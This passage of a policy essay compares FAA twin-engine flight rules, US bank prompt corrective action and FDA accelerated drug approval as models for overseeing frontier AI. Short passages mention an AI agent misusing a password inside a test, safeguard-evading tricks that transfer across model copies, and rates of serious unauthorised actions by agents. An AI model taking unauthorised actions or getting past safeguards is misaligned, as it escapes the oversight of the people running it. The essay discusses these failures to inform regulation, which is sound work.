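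In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost all its fuel through a leak its crew had not recognised, and glided to a landing in the Azores. It was the most alarming event the FAA describes from these years, and it had little to do with the shutdown rate. The FAA called the safe outcome extremely lucky. The 2007 rule required a warning that sounds while there is still enough fuel to divert. It also extended many ETOPS precautions to passenger airplanes with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport, since fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure don't depend on the number of engines.

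### What frontier AI has and lacks

The FAA had to count only one kind of failure, engine shutdowns, and even that needed a definition. If a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, it counts as a shutdown, but if the engine relights itself automatically, it does not. AI regulators have no comparable unit. As the sandbox tests showed, a model's failure rate depends heavily on what testers count as a failure.

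AI developers can learn from far more uses of their models than airlines can from flights. But an engine type stays in service for decades, while developers replace their models within months, and each new model starts with almost no record of its own. Developers would like regulators to accept tests in place of experience, as the FAA did for the Boeing 777. However, nobody has shown that 99% of a model's serious faults appear within any particular number of trials.

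Many AI failures are survivable, such as an agent misusing a password inside a test, and they provide useful evidence. But there is no accepted formula for estimating the risk of a catastrophe from them, as there is for estimating the risk of losing both engines by squaring the shutdown rate of one. Copies of a model are also much less independent than two engines, because a trick that gets past the safeguards of one copy will usually work on the others.

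Frontier AI has only part of the independent oversight that applies to twin-engine flights. Airlines must report every unplanned engine shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, and the FAA can ground an operation. METR and the UK AI Security Institute can test models but cannot withdraw them. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but it has no agreed failure rate at which to do so.

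A regulator could still extend one narrow permission in steps, such as how long an AI agent may work on a company's systems before a person checks its work. It might allow an hour at first, then a day once serious unauthorised actions fell below 0.02 per 1,000 hours of supervised work. Ten thousand agents running at once would complete the 150,000 hours needed to show this in 15 hours. But if the agents were all copies of one model doing similar tasks, those hours would be much weaker evidence than the same number of engine hours from thousands of separate flights.

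## Bank capital rules: supervision that tightens in steps

American bank regulators restrict a bank in steps as its finances weaken, whereas the FAA lets airlines fly farther from an airport as their engines prove reliable. Congress wrote the banking steps into law in 1991 under the name "prompt corrective action". Bank supervisors already had the power to intervene in a failing bank, and Congress wanted to make them use it in time. Amodei took bank supervisors as a model for evaluators working inside AI companies.

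### Capital and the delays of the 1980s

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million in loans and cash and $92 million in deposits has $8 million in capital. If it loses $5 million on bad loans, its owners bear the loss and it can still repay every depositor. If it loses $10 million, it is insolvent, and the federal deposit insurance fund must cover the $2 million shortfall, assuming all the deposits are insured.

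In the early 1980s many savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, ran out of capital. They had lent for decades at fixed rates and now had to pay depositors much higher interest. Closing them all would have cost more than their insurance fund held. Their regulator instead lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5% of deposits to 3% and left many insolvent associations open, hoping that they would recover.

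Waiting gave the owners a reason to gamble. Suppose an association with no capital left puts $10 million into a property scheme that has a 30% chance of making a $15 million profit and a 70% chance of losing everything. On average the scheme loses $2.5 million, but the owners keep the profit if it succeeds and the insurance fund pays if it fails.

Regulators of ordinary banks were slow too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Its report *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the problem. Regulators had many enforcement actions available but preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO judged that they should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases and proposed a "tripwire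 system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices. Congress adopted tripwires that December but based the binding ones on capital instead.

### The five categories

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so a Treasury bond counts for nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full. The three risk-based ratios define capital differently because some kinds absorb losses better than others. The narrowest definition, common equity tier 1, consists mostly of shareholders' money and retained profits.

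The ratios below come from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal rules. The consequences come mainly from the statute, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, on govinfo.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Few restrictions |
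| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital and stop growing |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must impose at least one stronger measure |
| Critically undercapitalised | | | | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

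A bank must meet all four ratios to stay in one of the top two categories. The last step uses tangible equity, which leaves out most assets that can't be sold separately, such as a bank's reputation.

### One bank's fall

A hypothetical bank has $200 million in cash and Treasury bonds and $800 million in business loans. It owes $916 million and has $84 million in capital, all of it common equity, so its three risk-based capital ratios are the same. Its borrowers then start to default.

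| Loans written off so far | Capital left | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $84 million | 10.5% | 8.4% | Well capitalised |
| $12 million | $72 million | 9.1% | 7.3% | Adequately capitalised |
| $26 million | $58 million | 7.5% | 6.0% | Undercapitalised |
| $40 million | $44 million | 5.8% | 4.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $66 million | $18 million | 2.5% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

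Once the bank has lost $26 million, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan, and the regulator then has about 60 days to rule on it. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its total assets, open a branch or enter a new line of business without special permission. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets, which is about $49 million for this bank.

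At $40 million, the regulator must pick at least one measure from a list, such as making the bank shrink or dismissing its directors. By default, it must force the bank to sell shares or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with related companies, and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, because desperate banks often offer high rates to attract money. The regulator may skip any of these default measures that it decides would not help. Senior executives can no longer receive bonuses without the regulator's written approval.

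At $66 million, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund. Congress wanted banks closed while they still had capital, and this one still reports $18 million. If its assets are worth what it reports, the receiver can sell them and repay everyone, and the fund loses little or nothing.

### The failures after 2007

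The plan had no serious test for years because very few banks failed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Then more than 300 failed between 2007 and 2010. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracks the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the problem list. A further 25 banks failed without first being classified as undercapitalised.

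All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had bypassed the steps. At the median loss, the invented bank would have cost the fund about $259 million, and the receiver would have recovered only about $657 million from assets the bank valued at $934 million. Administrative costs and forced sales in a bad market explain some of that gap, but a bank with a gap that large had probably used up its real capital long before its reported capital reached 2%.

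Many banks also deteriorated too quickly for the steps to work. Nearly half of the 270 spent two quarters or less undercapitalised before failing. A bank and its regulator may take about 105 days to agree on a plan, which left little time to carry one out. In 108 cases the bank skipped the first step, and 39 of those banks went straight to the last one.

Supervisors had usually noticed the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had appeared on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for later failures. The law required action only once capital was low, so supervisors could delay during the months when action would have helped most.

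### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top category, "well capitalised", when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company had reported a common equity ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), nearly twice the 6.5% that a bank needs for that category.

The bank served technology start-ups, whose deposits grew rapidly in 2020 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds when interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays $1.50 a year will sell for about $80 once buyers can get 4% elsewhere.

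The bank classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", meaning it intended to keep them until the borrower repaid. Accounting rules let a bank value such bonds at roughly what it paid, so a fall in their market price does not reduce its reported capital. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrealised losses on these bonds at about $15.2 billion at the end of 2022. The bank's capital was $15.5 billion. Deducting the whole loss, before any tax relief, would have left the bank with capital of about $0.3 billion, or less than 0.2% of its assets, which would have placed it in the bottom category.

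The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* notes that the bank's capital did not look low beside that of its peers, partly because of how it had classified its bonds. But the bank had published the losses, and its customers had good reason to care because about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, together about 86% of its deposits. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

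The Federal Reserve's staff had seen parts of the problem. By June 2022 its surveillance unit had identified the bank as having some of the largest unrealised losses on such bonds. In November, examiners discussed lowering its rating for interest-rate risk but did not plan to tell the bank until early 2023. They scheduled a full review of that risk for May. GAO found that the examiners had begun an enforcement action in the summer of 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

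Kupiec (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, told senators that supervisors already had ample powers under prompt corrective action to fix serious problems. The statute lets them treat a bank in unsafe condition as if it were in a lower capital category. But a well-capitalised bank moves down only to "adequately capitalised", where it faces few new restrictions, so the capital steps would have added little. Kupiec is right that supervisors had the authority to act, because they could have done more with their general powers, such as formal orders to change risky practices.

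### Why reported capital falls late

Losses on loans and bonds both show up late in a bank's reported capital, but for different reasons. With a loan, the borrower's business weakens, then the borrower misses payments, and the bank accepts only later that it will not get its money back. Bank managers estimate loan losses themselves and have an incentive to underestimate them, because admitting a loss can bring restrictions on the bank and end their bonuses. With bonds the bank plans to hold to maturity, it may never have to report a loss in its capital unless it sells them.

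GAO found earlier signs in the same public accounts, before most of the failures, which came in 2009 and 2010. At the end of 2007, nonperforming loans, mostly loans on which borrowers had fallen behind, were 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0% at healthy ones. GAO also built a statistical model from several such measures. As of early 2008, the average estimated risk of failure within a year was about 20% for banks that later failed without ever becoming undercapitalised, and about 3% for healthy banks.

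### Whether the mandatory steps helped

Regulators told GAO that the system gave state officials, who often faced strong pressure to keep a local bank open, a clear procedure for closing it. They also said that the 90-day deadline gave possible buyers time to inspect the bank, which led to higher bids. FDIC officials added that banks often held extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. Unlike a French firm that stays below 50 employees, a bank that avoids a threshold by holding more capital is doing what lawmakers wanted. That benefit would not show up in a study of failed banks, because some of the banks it saved would never have entered the sample.

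These are officials' accounts of their own work, and the measured effect is much weaker. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the fund's losses as a share of bank assets were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that went through the steps than for those that did not, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison is also poor because the 25 banks that bypassed the steps were generally larger and got into trouble in different ways. GAO could not observe how the same banks would have fared without the law, which is what Congress would most like to know.

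The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that GAO had studied an exceptionally bad period, when weak banks could hardly raise capital. GAO replied that such periods are when the system matters most. A review by Federal Reserve OIG (2011) and other inspectors general found that regulators had applied the steps properly but that the reliance on capital had limited what they could achieve.

The system may also constrain small banks more than large ones. GAO left 13 institutions out of its figures because they had stayed open with special government help. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely to get such help or extra time.

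### Earlier indicators and false alarms

In 2011, GAO mainly recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans or its dependence on one kind of borrower. In its survey of regulators, researchers and bankers, 26 of 28 respondents said a trigger based on asset quality would make the system more effective. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposed a measure of a bank's ability to cover its bad assets, which depositors could also use as an early warning.

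Congress had already tried something similar in a companion section of the 1991 law, which originally called for numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. In 1994 Congress gave regulators wide discretion over these standards, and regulators have seldom used them since. FDIC officials told GAO in 2024 that they had used the section to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018.

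An early indicator will also flag many healthy banks. Suppose that 3% of 7,000 banks will fail within a year, and that an indicator flags 80% of those and 10% of the healthy ones. It will flag 168 banks that fail and 679 that don't, so only about one flagged bank in five will fail. This accuracy is high enough to justify an inspection or a temporary limit on growth, but much too low to justify closing a bank.

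FDIC officials raised a harder problem, that the indicators relevant to past crises may not be relevant to future ones. Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports their view. In GAO's 2011 model, a bank with more bonds looked safer because it could sell them quickly if depositors wanted their money. Silicon Valley Bank held a very large stock of bonds, and losses on them ruined it. A trigger based on the bad property loans of 2008 would also have missed the bank's problems. Regulators would need several indicators and a duty to revise them, which would give banks more thresholds to dispute.

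Regulators have changed the capital thresholds more readily than the choice of indicator. Since GAO's 2011 review, they have raised the tier 1 requirements for the top two categories by two percentage points and added the common equity ratio. Code of Federal Regulations' *Assessment pricing methods* describes a further requirement for some of the largest banks, which had to keep a supplementary leverage ratio of at least 6% to count as well capitalised. This ratio also counts some commitments not listed among a bank's assets. More recently, regulators removed the 6% threshold from the category rules, which were last amended in December 2025, but large banks still become undercapitalised if the ratio falls below 3%.

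None of these changes would make the system respond earlier to losses that a bank has not yet reported. GAO asked Congress in 2024 to require triggers based on measures other than capital, but had seen no action by February 2026. In August 2026, Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their procedures for deciding when to escalate a concern.

### Steps that a supervisor may skip

The statute limits regulators' discretion most closely at its last step. A regulator that does not want to close a critically undercapitalised bank must take some other action, explain in writing why it would work better, and get the FDIC's agreement. That decision expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached the bottom category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The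 only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

Until a bank's capital runs low, a supervisor usually has to build a case for acting on an early warning but need not justify a delay to another agency. This discretion lets examiners respond to dangers that no rule anticipated, but in the cases GAO reviewed, they often had the warning and did not act on it.

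An AI regulator could make early action compulsory by keeping it mild. A sudden rise in unsafe behaviour in tests, an early sign, might automatically trigger an investigation and a pause in adding new customers. After serious incidents in real use, a later and clearer sign, the rules could require the developer to withdraw the model. To leave the model on sale, the regulator would have to publish its reasons, get a second agency to agree, and decide again after 90 days.

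## Accelerated drug approval: acting on partial evidence

Unlike bank supervisors, who often saw trouble early but waited for firmer evidence, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes acts on early evidence. Its accelerated approval route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early signs that it works, but the company must then finish a trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

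### What a surrogate endpoint can hide

Patients take a drug to live longer or feel better, but a trial may need years to measure either. Researchers can get an answer sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, a proxy such as tumour shrinkage that they expect to predict the benefit. Similarly, an AI developer expects a sandbox test to predict how a model will behave in real work.

Some surrogates have strong evidence behind them. In the rule that created accelerated approval, the FDA (1992) explained that it already approved drugs for lowering blood pressure because clinical trials had given very good evidence that doing so prevents illness and death. According to *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs*, researchers call such a surrogate validated, and a company can use it to get ordinary approval. Accelerated approval requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict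 a benefit.

The FDA also gave an example of a surrogate that had failed. Doctors had hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. A surrogate can fail because it has no causal connection with the outcome, or because the drug does other harm that only a large, long trial would reveal.

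Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so a trial can show that a cancer drug has an effect even without a comparison group. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) counted 230 accelerated approvals for cancer up to August 2025. Of these, 161 relied on trials with no comparison group, and just over half of the 161 involved fewer than 100 patients. Such trials cannot show whether patients live longer, since a tumour may shrink and then grow back, or side effects may cancel out the gain.

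### How AIDS led to the 1992 rule

*When to start antiretroviral treatment* reports that in the first trial of an AIDS drug, one of 145 patients taking AZT died over 24 weeks, compared with 19 of 137 taking a placebo. But the virus soon became resistant to AZT, and most patients fell ill again. In 1988 the campaign group ACT UP protested at the FDA to demand faster access to other drugs. A week later, the agency said it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after mid-stage trials, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*. *Fast Track* (Messner, 2008) traces the ideas behind these reforms to the 1960s and 1970s, but the epidemic made them urgent.

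In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, because a study showed that it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A year later the same study confirmed that patients who switched from AZT to ddI did modestly better. The activist Harrington (1996) thought this early case suggested that accelerated approval might work.

Experience with the next drug, ddC, suggested the opposite. Harrington says that its maker, Roche, promised follow-up studies but never carried them out. In 1993 another trial disappointed those who had expected AZT and ddC together to work better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. Harrington and his allies began to campaign for larger trials, which made them very unpopular with activists who cared most about access. Roche doubled the size of one trial of its next drug, saquinavir, to 3,000 patients.

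Saquinavir belonged to a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. By May 1996, trials had shown that it prolonged survival when combined with an older drug, and that another protease inhibitor, ritonavir, halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. A third, indinavir, reached patients that spring through accelerated approval based only on surrogate data. Combinations of such drugs can now restore near-normal life expectancy. Someone with advanced AIDS in 1996 could have died waiting two or three years for complete evidence.

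The same history also weakens the case for relying on surrogates. Ritonavir's maker measured deaths in only six months, before the drug was approved. When a disease kills quickly and a drug works well, a large enough trial can measure survival almost as fast as a surrogate. Harrington thought a much larger ddI trial would have produced an answer in six months instead of three years.

### From approval to a final decision

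Accelerated approval applies to a particular use of a drug, such as treating one kind of cancer after chemotherapy has failed. The company shows an effect on a surrogate, the FDA approves that use, and the company runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to regular approval. If it doesn't, the FDA may withdraw the approval, though companies usually give it up when asked.

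*FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes how a lung cancer drug recently went through this process. The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 based on how often tumours shrank and how long the response lasted. In a confirmatory trial of 724 people, median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with older chemotherapy. The company announced the result in June 2026, six years after the approval, and the FDA withdrew approval for that use less than four months later, on 30 September. Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects than chemotherapy (35% against 64%), so some patients might have preferred it if survival had been equal.

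Six years is not unusual. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer uses for which the FDA eventually withdrew approval. Between one and more than nine years passed before the first public report of a negative trial.

### How many cancer drugs proved their benefit

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) identified 129 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2023. Among the 46 approved by 2017, which had at least five years of follow-up, confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 and neither for 19. The other seven had no results yet.

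In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) followed a larger group up to November 2024 and looked only for longer survival.

| Study | Uses counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, approved 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% (survival or quality of life) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, approved 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 30% (survival only) |
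| Du and colleagues | 161, approved on trials without a comparison group, to August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% | Not counted |

In the JAMA study, the FDA moved 29 drug uses from accelerated to regular approval, but only 20 had a demonstrated benefit, so at least nine received regular approval without a demonstrated benefit. The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 19 were based on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. Another seven were based on tumour shrinkage, the kind of evidence that usually justifies accelerated approval, and one followed a negative trial.

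AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports Cliff's objection that the FDA loses much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then has more difficulty getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug. He accepted that survival is not always the best test, because in slower cancers later treatments also affect how long patients live. He therefore recommended collecting good data on quality of life as well. A missing result does not prove that a drug is useless, because researchers may not have measured its effect on patients.

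Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave 178,708 people in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, a total of 76,164 extra years of life, or about five months each on average. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use that proved to lengthen life, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. The extra cost to Medicare was about $20 billion.

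Drugs that don't work can also stay in this provisional state longer. Among six breast cancer uses, those with no survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to be converted to full approval or withdrawn, while those with one took 16.3 months. Suppose that half of all drugs work and that 100 patients start each drug every month. With those averages, 3,640 patients would take each ineffective drug before the FDA's final decision, and 1,630 would take each effective one. About 69% of these early patients would get no survival benefit, even though half the drugs worked. Six uses are too few to establish a general rate, but the example shows how slow trials can make early access less valuable than you would expect from the drugs' success rate.

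### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) reports that in the first trial, fewer of the women who took Makena gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was too limited to show whether their babies were healthier, but the FDA judged that later birth was reasonably likely to predict better health. The agency calls this kind of measure an intermediate clinical endpoint because a premature birth matters in itself, but the measure served the same purpose as a surrogate.

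The confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women as the earlier trial. It found no significant effect of Makena on births before 35 weeks, so it did not repeat the earlier result on premature birth. It also found no significant effect on death and serious illness among newborns, the outcome that mattered.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| 2019 | The company reports the failed confirmatory trial |
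| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

The confirmatory trial took about eight of the twelve years. Most of the rest went to a procedure that the regulations already called expedited. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its evidence, a deadline the FDA extended. The agency then took more than eight months to grant the request. Its acting commissioner stepped aside because she had worked on the matter before, and the two sides spent another year arguing over documents and preparing questions for outside advisers.

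Covis, which sold Makena, argued that the second trial had enrolled lower-risk women, mostly outside the United States. It wanted to keep selling the drug to a higher-risk group while it ran another trial. The FDA's scientists had looked for a group of women who benefited and found none. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during further research.

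Several advisers stressed that the evidence did not prove Makena ineffective, but they disagreed with Covis about what should happen when nobody knows whether a drug works. One of them, Dr Ellenberg, said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The patient representative said that if Makena were still on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than let a trial assign her treatment at random. Leaving the drug on the market could therefore have made it harder to find out whether it worked, though another adviser feared that withdrawing it would discourage women from joining a trial.

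Covis announced in March 2023 that it was voluntarily withdrawing Makena, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, but the FDA went ahead with its own decision. Fortune (2023) reports that the agency had never before formally forced such a drug off the market. Earlier companies had complied once the FDA made its intention clear, so officials had little experience with one that refused.

### What Congress changed in 2022

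Congress reformed the process in December 2022, while Makena's case was still open, but exempted withdrawals already under way. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions* (2023), the FDA must now set the conditions of any required confirmatory trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. RAPS notes that companies must also report their progress about every 180 days. The FDA can withdraw approval if a company does not pursue its trial diligently, even if nobody yet knows whether the drug works.

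The FDA can also require the trial to be under way before approval, when patients still have a strong reason to join. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer trials that began before approval finished sooner, though companies may start trials earlier for drugs they have more confidence in. Companies seem to have responded to the law. According to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*, confirmatory trials were running or complete for all but one of the new products that received accelerated approval in 2023.

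Congress replaced the old withdrawal hearing with a meeting, a written appeal and public comment. The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which it approved in February 2021 and withdrew in February 2024. In FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*, officials called the procedure an improvement, mainly because it used less of the agency's resources. They were judging their own work. Pepaxto's three years on the market also can't be directly compared with Makena's twelve, because the trial took up most of Makena's time.

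The law still says that the FDA "may" withdraw a drug after a failed trial, so officials can choose not to. The agency's new powers also cover only accelerated approvals. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that has an ordinary approval. FDA experts had opposed approving it in 2021, partly because of limited safety data, and the agency required another safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the drug's maker had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the dangers the study was supposed to measure.

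### When partial evidence can support a decision

A regulator can rely on a surrogate most safely after researchers have validated it by checking, across many past trials, whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. In cancer, Naci and colleagues describe the link between surrogates and survival as weak to moderate. But if the FDA insisted on full validation, it would have little use for accelerated approval, because a company with a validated surrogate can seek ordinary approval. The weaker the surrogate, the more the decision to approve depends on completing the confirmatory trial and being able to withdraw the approval.

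The confirmatory trial needs a deadline and should start before the drug is sold. It should also measure whether patients live longer or better. A trial that measures progression-free survival instead of tumour shrinkage may meet its deadline and still leave patients unsure whether the drug will help them do either.

Withdrawing approval protects only future patients. The 30,374 Medicare patients who took drugs for uses that later lost FDA approval could not get back the time they might have spent on a better treatment. Early approval is therefore easiest to justify when waiting is also very dangerous. Someone dying of AIDS in 1991 had few alternatives to an unproven drug, but many women offered Makena would have carried their babies to term without it.

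Congress could make withdrawal easier by having accelerated approvals expire on a fixed date unless the company had shown a benefit. Currently, a drug stays on sale until the FDA acts, so a company can profit from delay. With an expiry date, delay would put the company's sales at risk. Some trials run late for good reasons, and patients should not lose an effective drug as a result, so the FDA would need the power to grant a short extension and publish its reasons.
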